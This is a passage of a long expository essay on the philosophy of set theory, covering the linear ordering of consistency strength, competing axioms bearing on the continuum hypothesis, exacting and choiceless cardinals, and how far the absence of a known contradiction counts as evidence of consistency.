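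Every difference in consistency strength shows up only in models with nonstandard numbers. If S is weaker than T, some model satisfies Con(S) and not Con(T), and if T is really consistent, that model's proof of a contradiction from T must have a nonstandard code number. Some set theorists might ignore Hamkins's examples because they differ from one another only in such models, but this objection would rule out the whole ranking, including the part that set theorists admire. The complaint that Hamkins designed his examples to be incomparable is harder to answer, since none of them first came up in other mathematics.

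### Could the pattern come from the methods?

Set theorists built part of the line themselves. They often defined new large cardinals by strengthening old ones, for example by requiring more agreement between M and V, so these are unsurprisingly comparable. This does not explain why a statement about the length of sets has exactly the same strength as an inaccessible cardinal. Hamkins accepts that such matches are striking but thinks too few of them come from outside logic and set theory to establish a general pattern.

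He also suspects a bias in how set theorists compare theories. To prove that S and T are incomparable, one needs a model in which S is consistent and T is not, and another in which T is consistent and S is not. These two models must disagree about arithmetic. Forcing and passing to an inner model both leave a model's natural numbers unchanged, so set theorists who use only these methods will never discover an incomparable pair, even if many exist.

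This is a good reason not to infer much from the lack of known exceptions. But it doesn't explain why so many attempts to compare theories succeed, because the methods can also fail to give any answer. If natural theories were mostly incomparable, set theorists would fail far more often than they do. They do sometimes fail. For example, when Hamkins wrote, nobody knew how the strength of one supercompact cardinal compares with that of two strongly compact ones, or exactly how strong the proper forcing axiom is. Meadows still counted the strength of the proper forcing axiom as an open question in 2025, though most experts expect it to equal that of a supercompact cardinal.

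### Walsh's search for a structure behind the pattern

James Walsh takes the pattern as real and looks for an exact property that could replace the word "natural". In a survey whose journal version appeared in December 2025, he suggests that natural theories are equivalent in strength to theories built by repeatedly adding soundness principles to a simple base. Con(T) is the simplest of these principles. If this holds for all natural theories, they line up by strength because each matches a stage of the same process.

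Some of his evidence concerns computable rules that turn each sentence φ into another sentence, where a stronger φ never gives a weaker result. Antonio Montalbán and Walsh proved that no such rule always adds something to a consistent φ while always adding less than the consistency of PA + φ. Rosser's construction does add less, but it breaks the condition on strength, because rewording φ can change the result. In this exact sense, a consistency statement is the smallest uniform step up in strength, and artificial sentences like η do not come from a uniform step.

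The condition about stronger sentences is essential. Volodya Shavrukov and Albert Visser found a rule that always adds less than consistency and gives equivalent results for equivalent sentences, but under it a stronger sentence sometimes gives a weaker result. Hamkins has a more general doubt, since set theorists call "there is a supercompact cardinal" natural without thinking of it as the output of a rule for strengthening theories. He also warns against defining "natural" in a way that makes the thesis true.

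Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov used a stricter ranking, in which T is above S if T proves that S is sound for a certain class of statements about all sets of natural numbers. They proved that no sequence of theories that are sound in this sense descends forever, whether or not the theories are natural. When mathematicians prove the consistency of one natural theory in another, they often prove this kind of soundness too, so the theorem partly explains why natural theories do not descend forever. It doesn't explain why they are comparable. In *Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory*, Jeon and Walsh (2023) found related principles for set theory that put large classes of theories in a single well-ordered line, but these also measure strength differently.

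Other results concern consistency strength itself. Lev Beklemishev's 2004 analysis of PA used a family of weaker theories, built from soundness principles, that line up roughly by consistency strength. Pakhomov and Lazar (2026) took a similar approach to stronger theories in *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering*. They started with a weak theory of sets of natural numbers and built others by repeatedly applying a few operations, most of which add soundness principles. They proved that consistency strength well-orders the resulting theories. These include several theories that logicians had already studied for other reasons.

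Pakhomov and Lazar also give a simpler argument that works for any family of theories satisfying certain conditions. The main condition is that the soundness of the weaker theories in the family determines which of the relevant statements each theory proves. If some theories were incomparable, we could choose two incomparable theories that are as low in the order as possible. The same theories would lie below both, so the two would be equivalent, and therefore comparable. But all the theories in their main result are far weaker than ZFC, and the paper leaves open how many of the natural theories in that range the result covers. Nobody has a similar proof for large cardinals.

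### What the line is evidence for

Natural theories also tend to agree about concrete statements, and Meadows traces this to the way set theorists compare them. Let φ be a statement whose truth value does not change under forcing or in passing to an inner model, such as any statement of arithmetic. Suppose S is weaker than T, and T does not prove φ. Then φ is false in some model of T. We can pass to an inner model with the large cardinal that matches T, cut it off at a stage with the smaller cardinal that matches S, and use forcing to get a model of S. Since φ is still false there, S does not prove it either. So T proves every statement of this kind that S proves. A mathematician who cannot decide between two such theories can safely use the weaker one's arithmetical theorems as long as one of the theories is true.

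Hamkins points out that the agreement fails if we count bare consistency statements as natural. Let T be ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal $\kappa$. T proves that every arithmetical theorem of ZFC is true, because $V_\kappa$ is a model of ZFC with the same natural numbers. So T proves "if ZFC refutes Con(T), then Con(T) is false". The theory ZFC + Con(T) is stronger than T, but it cannot prove this statement, because it would then prove its own consistency. Steel answers that ZFC + Con(T) is not a natural theory, and that set theorists should assume that the cardinals exist rather than merely that they are consistent. Yet many published theorems assume only the consistency of a large cardinal.

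The equivalences also provide more ways to refute large cardinal axioms. If someone derived a contradiction from the measurability of all projective sets, Solovay's proof would turn it into a contradiction in ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal. But the equivalences themselves are not evidence that either theory is consistent, since they would hold even if both were inconsistent.

They are even weaker evidence that large cardinals exist. The encyclopedia entry observes that incompatible theories appear in the same line. For example, ZFC with V = L and an inaccessible cardinal ranks below ZFC with a measurable cardinal, which refutes V = L. A place in the line therefore cannot be a sign of truth. The entry leaves open whether large cardinals gain some support from being used to compare other theories.

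The measurability of every projective set does not imply that an inaccessible cardinal exists. If we apply Solovay's construction to a model with exactly one inaccessible cardinal, the forcing turns that cardinal into ω₁ and creates no new inaccessibles. In the resulting model, every projective set is measurable and there are no inaccessible cardinals.

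## When successful axioms conflict

Determinacy answers the main questions about definable sets of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis (CH) concerns all sets of reals, and the extrinsic evidence about it conflicts. CH amounts to the claim that there are ℵ₁ real numbers, the smallest uncountable size. Some axioms with impressive consequences imply CH, and others imply that there are ℵ₂ real numbers, the next size up. If CH has a definite truth value, some of these axioms are false.

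### Why large cardinals leave the question open

Gödel hoped that large cardinals would settle CH. Koellner (2011), in *The Continuum Hypothesis*, finds Gödel's choice of test case ironic, because large cardinals settle the main questions about statements simpler than CH but not CH itself.

The reason is an argument of Lévy and Solovay. Suppose κ is measurable, with an embedding j from V to M. We can make CH true or false by a forcing construction much smaller than κ, and j leaves the construction unchanged because it leaves small sets unchanged. Each set in the new model has a name τ in the old one, so we can extend j to the new model by sending the set named by τ to the set named by j(τ). The extended j is still an elementary embedding with critical point κ, so κ is still measurable. Similar arguments work for the other standard large cardinals, so each of them, if consistent with ZFC,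 is consistent with CH and with its negation.

Large cardinals rule out a counterexample to CH in L(ℝ), but Martin doubted that such results are evidence for CH. The results rely on the perfect set property, and the axiom of choice easily gives sets that lack it, so the definable sets are not typical. CH would also fail if some function mapped the reals onto the ordinals below ω₂, the first ordinal of size ℵ₂. Matthew Foreman and Magidor tried to prove from large cardinals that L(ℝ) contains no such function. In 1991 Woodin showed that forcing can produce one in L(ℝ), whatever large cardinals exist.

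### V = L and the objection that it restricts

V = L implies CH, because every real number in L appears at a countable stage, there are ℵ₁ countable stages, and each adds only countably many reals. The axiom also settles nearly every other question that set theorists have asked, apart from consistency statements and their relatives. Gödel called it a natural completion of the axioms because it makes the vague notion of an arbitrary infinite set definite (quoted in Muñoz Pérez, 2025, *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory*). Set theorists have not adopted V = L, so they do not take the best axiom to be the one that answers the most questions.

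Most set theorists reject V = L because it limits which sets can exist. The standard example is Scott's theorem that V = L rules out measurable cardinals. Suppose V = L, and let κ be the least measurable cardinal, with an elementary embedding j from V to an inner model M. Every inner model contains L, so M = V. By elementarity, j(κ) is the least measurable cardinal in M, and therefore in V. But j(κ) is greater than κ, a contradiction.

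This alone proves only that one of the two axioms is false. To decide between them, Maddy uses the maxim that set theory should be as rich as possible, which she turned into a formal test. Someone who accepts a measurable cardinal can still study V = L, since it holds in the inner model L, and can also prove that structures unlike anything in L exist, whereas someone who accepts V = L has no inner model with a measurable cardinal. By this test, V = L is restrictive, and a set theorist loses nothing by rejecting it.

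A defender of V = L can fairly reply that if some countable, well-founded model satisfies ZFC with a measurable cardinal, then L contains such a model too. A real number can code a countable model, the statement that such a code exists is $\Sigma^1_2$, and Shoenfield's theorem shows that V and L agree on $\Sigma^1_2$ sentences. People who accept V = L can therefore study measurable cardinals in these models and prove the same theorems about them. Maddy's test excludes these models because they leave out almost all the ordinals, whereas L includes every one. How much that difference matters is a judgement about what counts as a fair interpretation.

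Barton (2023) argues in *Are Large Cardinal Axioms Restrictive?* that the same test can count against large cardinals. He considers a hypothesis, based on work by Sy-David Friedman, that any sentence true in an inner model of a forcing extension of V is already true in an inner model of V. The forcing can be as large as V itself, as long as it preserves the axioms. The hypothesis looks like a way of saying that V is rich in inner models.

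Yet the hypothesis implies that there are no inaccessible cardinals. Forcing can add a real number x for which no stage of L[x] satisfies ZFC, and by the hypothesis, V already contains such an x. If κ were inaccessible, stage κ of L[x] would satisfy ZFC, so no cardinal is inaccessible. Large cardinals can still exist inside inner models, and Barton shows that many theories that place them in V are restrictive by Maddy's test. He does not conclude that set theorists should abandon large cardinals, which could still be used to measure consistency strength. The best defense of large cardinals is that the hypothesis implies analytic determinacy is false, so anyone who accepts the case for determinacy has a reason to reject the hypothesis, but this defense relies on evidence other than richness.

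### Forcing axioms and ℵ₂

Forcing axioms assert that many of the objects forcing could add already exist. Even a weak one refutes CH. Given any list of ℵ₁ real numbers, Cohen's forcing adds a new real, and for each real on the list we can require the new one to differ from it. A forcing axiom that handles ℵ₁ requirements at once provides a real in V that meets them all, so this real is not on the list.

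No such axiom can cover every kind of forcing. One kind adds a list of all the countable ordinals, indexed by the natural numbers. If V contained a list that met the ℵ₁ requirements, one for each countable ordinal to appear on it, ω₁ would be countable, which is false. In 1988 Foreman, Magidor and Shelah proposed Martin's maximum, which goes about as far as possible. It covers every forcing that keeps the stationary subsets of ω₁ stationary, where a set is stationary if it meets every closed, unbounded set of countable ordinals. They proved it consistent relative to a supercompact cardinal.

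Martin's maximum implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers. Asperó (2025) notes in *(Short) memory iterations and side conditions* that the weaker Martin's axiom allows the continuum to be arbitrarily large, and that some axioms of intermediate strength also allow a large continuum. The evidence against CH is therefore broader than the evidence for ℵ₂, which depends on the strong axioms.

Supporters value these axioms for the general theorems they yield. Assuming CH instead tends to give "a paradise of counterexamples," Magidor says in Quanta Magazine's *How Many Numbers Exist?* (2021). *Martin's maximum revisited* (Viale, 2017) shows another advantage of a stronger version called Martin's maximum⁺⁺. If this axiom holds and there is a proper class of Woodin cardinals, a wide class of forcing constructions cannot change whether many statements about sets of size up to ℵ₁ are true.

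In the 1990s Woodin reached ℵ₂ by a different route. Assuming determinacy in L(ℝ), he found a forcing construction that extends L(ℝ) to a model of ZFC. His axiom (∗), pronounced "star", states that determinacy holds in L(ℝ) and that the subsets of ω₁ are exactly those in an extension produced by this construction. Koellner describes two attractive features of the extension. If there is a proper class of Woodin cardinals, forcing over V cannot change what is true in the extension. The extension is also maximal for statements of the form "for every X there is a Y" about sets of size up to ℵ₁, because any such statement that forcing can make true already holds in it. The negation of CH has this form, since it is the statement that for every list of ℵ₁ reals there is a real not on the list.

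Woodin used these ideas to argue that CH is false. His argument assumes a proper class of Woodin cardinals and a strong form of his Ω conjecture, an unproved claim about a logic designed to be immune to forcing. Under these assumptions, some axioms settle every statement about sets of size up to ℵ₁ in a way that forcing cannot change, and all such axioms refute CH. Koellner sets out a partly parallel case for CH. In 1985 Woodin proved from large cardinals that CH settles, in the same sense, every $\Sigma^2_1$ statement, which says that some set of reals has a certain simple kind of property. But nobody has shown that this result extends to the next level of complexity. Koellner judged in 2011 that neither case was decisive.

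For decades many set theorists suspected that Martin's maximum and (∗) were incompatible. In *Martin's Maximum⁺⁺ implies Woodin's axiom (∗)*, published in 2021, Asperó and Schindler proved that a strengthened version of Martin's maximum implies (∗). They had announced a proof in 2012 but withdrew it after Woodin found a mistake. Their idea was to build a forcing construction that adds a witness to the statements that (∗) requires to be true. In 2018 Asperó found the missing step, a way to ensure that the construction keeps stationary sets stationary. The forcing axiom then guarantees that V already contains the witness.

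Schindler suggests that this agreement is a sign that people got something right. Koellner, who doubts (∗), told Quanta Magazine that the theorem could equally be evidence against the forcing axiom. He finds it strange that under (∗) the structure of a large class of sets mirrors that of a much smaller one. The theorem is weaker evidence than the derivations of determinacy from incompatible theories, because both axioms were already known to imply that there are ℵ₂ reals, and because any doubt about (∗) now also applies to Martin's maximum⁺⁺.

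### Woodin's change of mind

By the time of this theorem, Woodin had come to believe that CH is true, partly because of the same mirroring that troubles Koellner. Under (∗), one can translate statements about sets of size up to ℵ₁ into statements about countable sets, which fits badly with the idea that larger sets bring something new.

He also objects that (∗) covers too little, because it gives a theory of sets of ℵ₁ reals but not of all sets of reals. He had proposed two stronger axioms, (∗)⁺ and (∗)⁺⁺, to fill this gap. In *The equivalence of Axiom (∗)⁺ and Axiom (∗)⁺⁺*, Woodin (2025) proved that the two are equivalent and that (∗)⁺ fails in all the known models of Martin's maximum⁺⁺. He concludes that forcing axioms are "doomed". A supporter can answer that the known models all come from similar constructions, so another kind of model might satisfy both Martin's maximum⁺⁺ and (∗)⁺.

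Woodin's main positive reason comes from inner models. Set theorists have built many models that resemble L but contain larger cardinals. Each gives an axiom like V = L, but the axiom contradicts some stronger large cardinal, so nobody considers these axioms plausible. Woodin discovered that this pattern should stop at a supercompact cardinal. If an inner model inherits a supercompact cardinal from V in the expected way, it also inherits all the stronger large cardinals known at the time. A model of this kind that resembles L would provide an axiom, V = Ultimate-L, that has the completeness of V = L without ruling out large cardinals, and it would imply CH.

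| Axiom | Number of reals | Measurable cardinals | Determinacy in L(ℝ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = L | ℵ₁ | Refutes them | Refutes it |
| Martin's maximum⁺⁺ | ℵ₂ | Compatible with them | Implies it |
| V = Ultimate-L | ℵ₁ | Implies them | Implies it |

We therefore cannot use determinacy to choose between the last two rows. Koellner says in Scientific American's *Dispute over Infinity Divides Mathematicians* that forcing axioms and V = Ultimate-L also lead to opposite answers to a list of questions in other fields.

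The case for V = Ultimate-L is incomplete, because it depends on a conjecture that the right inner model exists. In 2021 Woodin was 400 pages into an attempted proof. Even a proof might not settle CH. Koellner describes variants of the axiom that should be just as complete and compatible with large cardinals, and one of these variants implies that CH is false. Choosing among these axioms would take some further kind of evidence.

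### Cardinals that require undefinable sets

V = Ultimate-L also implies that every set belongs to HOD, the class of hereditarily ordinal definable sets. A set is ordinal definable if some formula defines it using only ordinals as parameters. It is hereditarily ordinal definable if it, its members, their members, and so on are all ordinal definable.

Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, which is stronger than a supercompact one, then HOD is either very close to V or very far from it. In the first case, every singular (non-regular) cardinal above the extendible cardinal is also singular in HOD and has the same next cardinal there. In the second, all sufficiently large regular cardinals are measurable in HOD. The HOD conjecture states that ZFC rules out the second case. Woodin's Ultimate-L conjecture implies the HOD conjecture, so refuting the HOD conjecture would also refute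 the Ultimate-L conjecture.

Exacting cardinals, which Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke introduced in 2024, are incompatible with V = HOD, whereas the standard large cardinals are all compatible with it. Kunen's theorem rules out an elementary embedding of a high stage $V_\zeta$ into itself that fixes a cardinal λ below ζ and moves something below λ. A cardinal λ is exacting if such embeddings exist after we shrink their domain to some subset X of $V_\zeta$ that contains λ and every element of $V_\lambda$, and that satisfies the same statements about its members as $V_\zeta$ does. We can choose the embedding j to fix all ordinals up to any given bound below λ.

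A short argument shows that V ≠ HOD:

- Let κ be the least ordinal that j moves. By Kunen's theorem, j fixes no ordinal between κ and λ. The sequence κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)), … must therefore climb all the way to λ, since j would fix any lower limit. So λ is singular in V.
- Suppose λ were also singular in HOD. HOD has a definable well-ordering, so we could take the first sequence in HOD that is shorter than λ and climbs to λ. This sequence is definable from λ, so j fixes it. If we choose j to fix every ordinal up to the sequence's length, j also fixes each of its terms. But some of those terms lie between κ and λ, which is impossible. So λ is regular in HOD.

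V therefore contains a sequence that HOD lacks. In *Large Cardinals Beyond HOD*, Aguilera, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) ranked these cardinals by consistency strength. An exacting cardinal is stronger than I3, the axiom Laver used, and weaker than I2, the next standard axiom above it. A cardinal is ultraexacting if X also contains the restriction of j to $V_\lambda$. The existence of an ultraexacting cardinal has the same consistency strength as I0, which asserts that some $L(V_{\lambda+1})$ has an elementary embedding into itself that moves an ordinal below λ. Anyone who thinks I0 is consistent with ZFC should therefore think the same of an ultraexacting cardinal.

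An exacting cardinal above an extendible one would make HOD far from V, so the HOD conjecture is false if ZFC is consistent with that arrangement. But Aguilera and colleagues showed that if I2 is consistent, so is an exacting cardinal below an extendible one with HOD close to V. The known proofs that an exacting cardinal can lie above an extendible one start from cardinals so large that they contradict the axiom of choice, and nobody knows whether those cardinals are consistent even with ZF.

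In *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals*, Lücke and Alejandro Poveda showed that if an exacting cardinal can exist above an extendible one, ZFC has a model with exacting cardinals above every ordinal. Earlier constructions had produced only one exacting cardinal at a time, but Lücke and Poveda obtained such a model from I2. The consequence could have turned out to be inconsistent, so this result is some evidence that the arrangement is consistent, but the evidence is modest because I2 alone was enough to obtain the model. They also proved that, if a weak form of the HOD conjecture holds, no exacting cardinal is a limit of exacting cardinals. As of September 2026, it was still unknown whether ZFC rules out an exacting cardinal above an extendible one.

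Small forcing constructions preserve exacting cardinals, so these cardinals do not settle CH either. But they weaken one argument for V = Ultimate-L, that it excludes no large cardinals. Its defenders can deny that exacting cardinals should count as large cardinals, and exacting cardinals do behave oddly. For example, two ultraexacting cardinals are far stronger than two I0 cardinals, although a single ultraexacting cardinal has the same strength as a single I0 cardinal. Aguilera and colleagues argue that the new cardinals are natural because they also follow from reflection principles like those that give familiar large cardinals. If the defenders exclude them because they contradict V = HOD, compatibility with large cardinals no longer supports V = Ultimate-L.

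### What success is evidence of

Koellner, Steel and Woodin treat success as evidence of truth, much as physicists do. Woodin, a leading expert, built an elaborate extrinsic case against CH and then rejected its conclusion, which is a problem for this view. Their best reply is that scientists also change their minds, and that Woodin changed his in response to theorems. He acknowledges that a surprising discovery could change his mind again. Steel wants a theory that can interpret as much mathematics as possible. This goal supports large cardinals but does not clearly favor either answer to CH, since forcing can turn a model of one answer into a model of the other.

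Maddy appeals to mathematical depth, her term for fruitfulness, unifying power and similar virtues. She holds that an axiom's depth does not depend on anyone's preferences, and that the whole mathematical community could be wrong about it. In *Defending the Axioms* (2011) she allowed that CH might have a truth value that nobody ever discovers, because nobody ever appreciates the axiom that would settle it.

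Heron, in *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*, accepts that whether an axiom unifies many results is objective, but denies that the overall ranking of axioms is objective. Ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give unity relative to simplicity or the number of questions answered, and no theorem about sets determines these weights. Physicists can adjust their weights when experiments contradict their predictions, but set theorists have no comparable experiments. Heron concludes that two people could know all the mathematics, make no errors of reasoning and still disagree about CH. He proposes defining a question as absolutely undecidable when this kind of disagreement about it is possible.

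The dispute over CH fits Heron's description well. Forcing axioms are better at giving general theorems about sets of size ℵ₁, while V = Ultimate-L promises to settle more questions. But theorems can narrow the choice. Heron mentions in a note that some programs would end if a conjecture they depend on turned out to be false. Ultimate-L depends on the HOD conjecture in this way. A realist can also reject Heron's definition of undecidability, because two people can weigh the same evidence differently and one of them can still be right.

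From the start, Feferman and Shelah drew weaker conclusions from an axiom's success. Feferman thought that the idea of an arbitrary subset of an infinite set was too vague for CH to be a definite problem. If so, an axiom's success could show that it was useful, but not whether CH is true, because there would be no fact about CH. A defender of new axioms can reply that mathematicians often make a vague idea precise by developing its theory. This reply works best when all the theories lead to the same precise idea, as different definitions of a computable function did. Theories of arbitrary subsets have not done so. Shelah pictures many possible set theories that all satisfy ZFC. He values extra axioms for their rich consequences without concluding that they are true. The best objection to his view applies to determinacy but not to CH. Many incompatible strong theories imply determinacy, which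 is hard to explain if success shows only that an axiom is useful.

Hamkins goes further and holds that many universes of sets exist, with CH true in some and false in others. He says set theorists have worked in both kinds for so long that they will refuse to call any axiom that settles CH a truth about sets. Kant thinks he is probably right that the community as a whole will not adopt such an axiom, but her reason is that some set theorists already accept axioms beyond ZFC while others don't want any. She also notes that his argument would apply to large cardinals too, since set theorists know models with and without them.

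Familiarity with a model is also weak evidence that it is legitimate. Logicians know many models in which PA is inconsistent, but few conclude that the question of whether PA is consistent has no answer. Koellner uses this point against anyone who accepts every consistent theory. To prove that such models exist, one must assume that PA is consistent, and therefore that the statement "PA is inconsistent" is false, even though it holds in the models. A pluralist can answer that the background theory used in this proof is only one choice among many. Koellner replies that nobody can then state the view completely, because each attempt needs another background theory.

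A more cautious pluralist accepts large cardinals and counts a statement as true only if it holds in every universe that can be reached by forcing or by undoing it. CH then has no truth value. Woodin objects that if his Ω conjecture is true, then on this view a large class of truths about all sets would be computable from truths about sets no larger than the first Woodin cardinal. This conflicts with the idea that V is too rich to describe from below. According to Koellner, the pluralist's best option is to admit that some statements are true even though forcing can change their truth value, but the pluralist then has to explain why CH is not one of them.

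Barton and colleagues think the debate relies too much on the division between intrinsic and extrinsic justification. They propose a single kind of justification, which an axiom has if it helps explain the mathematics that people already accept. This fits the history of V = L, which Gödel first supported because it clarified the concept of set and which others later rejected partly because of its consequences. Heron objects that nobody has a good account of how an axiom explains a theorem rather than merely implying it. Barton and colleagues could reply that scientists also recognise good explanations without an agreed theory of explanation. But CH is also a hard case for their proposal, because forcing axioms and V = Ultimate-L explain different things.

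Another possibility is that confidence should vary with the question. In *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, Yong Cheng argues that how well one can justify choosing between an arithmetical sentence and its negation depends on the strength of the set theory needed to decide it. Koellner's position also varies with the question. He rejects pluralism about arithmetic and about the sets of reals that determinacy governs, but treats pluralism about CH as a last resort if mathematicians find that no theoretical reason can decide it. A pluralist can object that Cheng's criteria for choosing theories, which include extrinsic success, come from the practice they are supposed to justify. Cheng grants that the criteria are not neutral, but argues that consistency alone is too weak a standard. His scale does not extend directly to CH, because CH is not an arithmetical sentence and neither it nor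 its negation adds to the consistency strength of ZFC.

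## What the absence of a contradiction shows

Anyone who weighs forcing axioms against V = Ultimate-L assumes that both are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the problem of consistency, which is how far up the ranking by strength theories remain free of contradictions, from the problem of selection, which is which of the consistent theories at a given strength to prefer. The problem of consistency has no complete solution, because a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency, and a proof in a stronger theory persuades only people who already trust that theory. Defenders of the strongest axioms therefore often rely on the fact that nobody has found a contradiction. This is good evidence only if somebody would probably have found one by now if there were one to find.

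### Searches that should never end

A computer can go through the proofs in T one by one and stop if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. Con(T) amounts to the prediction that it never stops, which a finite run could refute but not confirm.

Programmers have compressed this search into very small Turing machines, idealised computers with a fixed number of internal states that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one square at a time. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists machines for which ZFC, if it is consistent and sound, cannot prove whether they halt. The first, from May 2016, had 7,910 states, and by August 2025 the smallest known had 432. On October 19, 2026, Elliot Glazer, working with ChatGPT, found a machine with 230 states that halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the result. Vladimir Reshetnikov got down to 215 states two days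 later. Glazer's machine looks for a contradiction in a theory with the same consistency strength as ZFC that is much shorter to write down. theHigherGeometer (2026) describes that theory as apparently a single axiom schema.

An even smaller machine, with 192 states, halts if and only if W. V. Quine's 1937 set theory New Foundations is inconsistent. An account quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) credits svennik-alt-account with finding the machine on November 16, 2026, using GPT-6 Astra.

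Running either machine would tell us almost nothing, because even small machines can run for an extremely long time before they halt. A five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and halts does so within 47,176,870 steps. But Aaronson reports in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that some six-state machine halts only after more steps than an exponential tower of fifteen 10s. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a contributor to the same project raised this bound twice in June 2025. So a 230-state machine that has not halted after a trillion steps could still halt much later.

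If we knew the largest number of steps that any halting 230-state machine takes, we could in principle run Glazer's machine for that long and find out whether ZFC is consistent. But PA together with the correct value proves Con(ZFC), so if ZFC is sound, it cannot prove what that value is.

The machine also goes through proofs in a mechanical order, so it would have to get past an enormous number of pointless ones before reaching even Russell's paradox, which takes only a few lines. Any evidence for consistency has to come from people or programs that look for contradictions in likely places.

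### Systems that failed

Logicians have found contradictions in several systems that their authors proposed in earnest:

| System | Proposed | Refutation published or sent | Source of the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* | 1893 | 1902, Russell | Every property determines a set |
| Alonzo Church's first logic | 1932 | 1935, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser | Functions apply to anything, including themselves |
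| Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, first edition | 1940 | 1942, Rosser | Too many classes can be members of other classes |
| Reinhardt cardinals with choice | 1967 | 1971, Kunen | V has an elementary embedding into itself |
| Per Martin-Löf's type theory | 1971 | 1972, Jean-Yves Girard | There is a type of all types, which belongs to itself |

None of these systems lasted ten years, but that does not show that a theory which has lasted a century is consistent, because the table can only include contradictions that somebody found. A system with a well-hidden contradiction would still count as a success. The dates also depend on how much attention each system received. Frege had few readers, and Russell found his paradox while thinking about a theorem of Cantor's.

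The failures did limited damage. Church kept the part of his system that deals with functions, now called the lambda calculus. Hao Wang repaired Quine's system in 1950 by restricting which classes can be members. Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with a series of types, each belonging to the next. Similarly, a contradiction in a large cardinal axiom need not affect ZFC, just as Kunen's theorem did not.

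Mathematicians have also announced contradictions that did not exist. Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician who doubted the induction axioms of PA, announced in September 2011 that he had proved PA inconsistent. Within days Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found an error in how he had applied a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's to a series of theories, and Nelson withdrew the claim. His failure is better evidence that PA is consistent than the fact that an ordinary number theorist has never come across a contradiction, because Nelson was capable, expected a contradiction and had spent years looking for one.

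### Kunen's theorem

Four of the five contradictions come from some kind of self-application or from collections that are too large. Kunen's is different, and nothing about a Reinhardt cardinal makes it obvious. Set theorists usually strengthen large cardinal axioms by making the inner model M more like V, and William Reinhardt took this to its limit, M = V.

Woodin later found a shorter proof of Kunen's theorem. Suppose j : V → V is an elementary embedding with critical point κ, and let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Then j fixes λ, so it also fixes λ⁺, the next cardinal. Let S be the set of ordinals below λ⁺ that are limits of increasing sequences indexed by the natural numbers.

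- The axiom of choice lets us divide S into κ disjoint sets $S_\alpha$, one for each α below κ, all of them stationary. As with countable ordinals, this means that each one meets every closed, unbounded set of ordinals below λ⁺.
- Applying j to this division gives a division of S into j(κ) disjoint stationary sets $T_\beta$. Since κ is less than j(κ), one of them is $T_\kappa$.
- The ordinals that j fixes are unbounded in λ⁺, and j also fixes the limit of any increasing sequence of them indexed by the natural numbers. Every stationary subset of S therefore contains a fixed ordinal. Let σ be one in $T_\kappa$.
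- σ also belongs to $S_\alpha$ for some α below κ. By elementarity, j(σ) belongs to $T_{j(\alpha)}$. But j fixes both σ and α, so σ belongs to $T_\alpha$, which has no members in common with $T_\kappa$.

This is a contradiction. The first step of the proof requires choice. Mohammd's *Contributions to the Theory of Large Cardinals Beyond Choice* gives another proof, based on functions that eventually overtake j, which also uses choice. The paper describes whether ZF alone rules out a Reinhardt cardinal as still an open question.

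### Reinhardt cardinals without choice

Around 1990 Woodin asked his graduate students at Berkeley to look for a contradiction in ZF using a notion even stronger than a Reinhardt cardinal. According to Mohammd, nobody has refuted these cardinals, now called Berkeley cardinals. This is some evidence that they are consistent with ZF, since the definition was designed to be refuted. But the evidence is limited, because few people work on large cardinals without choice, and those who do lack many of the standard tools.

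Experts also agree much less about choiceless cardinals than about large cardinals compatible with choice. McCallum (2026), in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF*, recalls that Bagaria, Koellner and Woodin described two possible futures for set theory. In one, mathematicians prove conjectures which imply that the choiceless cardinals are inconsistent, and in the other, they become confident that these cardinals are consistent.

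McCallum's paper, submitted in January 2026, offers a proof that ZF refutes nearly all of them. The proof concerns embeddings of the stage $V_{\lambda+3}$ into itself that preserve only a simple class of statements. A Reinhardt embedding fixes λ, so restricting it to that stage gives an embedding of this kind. McCallum uses a forcing construction of Woodin's that turns such an embedding into a model of ZFC with very large cardinals.

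Farmer Schlutzenberg showed that ZF with an embedding of $V_{\lambda+2}$ into itself has the same consistency strength as ZFC with I0. If McCallum's proof worked one stage lower, at $V_{\lambda+2}$, it would therefore refute I0 as well. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft pointed out that McCallum has to explain why it does not, and he argues that the proof needs the extra stage.

McCallum has claimed such results before. On December 28, 2017, he reported an error in one attempt in *attempted proof that choiceless cardinals are inconsistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. The next day he submitted *The choiceless cardinals are inconsistent*, which offered a proof in ZF, but Mohammd's later thesis still describes the question as open.

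The 2026 proof does not appear to have settled it either. No public acceptance, refutation or withdrawal was known by early December. In September 2026, *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* still included theorems about Reinhardt cardinals in ZF. The same month, *Compactness beyond choice and HOD* characterised Berkeley cardinals by compactness properties, under which a set of sentences has a model if its smaller parts do. If McCallum is right, the known arguments that an exacting cardinal can lie above an extendible one fail, because they start from choiceless cardinals that he would have refuted.

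### Fifty years without a contradiction

Bayes's theorem shows how much survival should raise our confidence. Let q be the initial probability that a system is inconsistent. Let p be the chance, in any one year, that mathematicians find a contradiction if there is one. If n years pass without a contradiction, the probability that the system is inconsistent becomes

$$\frac{q(1-p)^n}{q(1-p)^n + (1-q)}.$$

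Suppose q is 0.2 and n is 50. If p is 0.1, an inconsistent system would have only about a 0.5% chance of lasting that long without anyone finding a contradiction, so the probability of inconsistency falls from 0.2 to about 0.001. If p is 0.01, that chance is about 61%, and the probability of inconsistency falls only to about 0.13.

| Chance of finding an existing contradiction | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
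|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 0.08 | 0.001 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.01 a year | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
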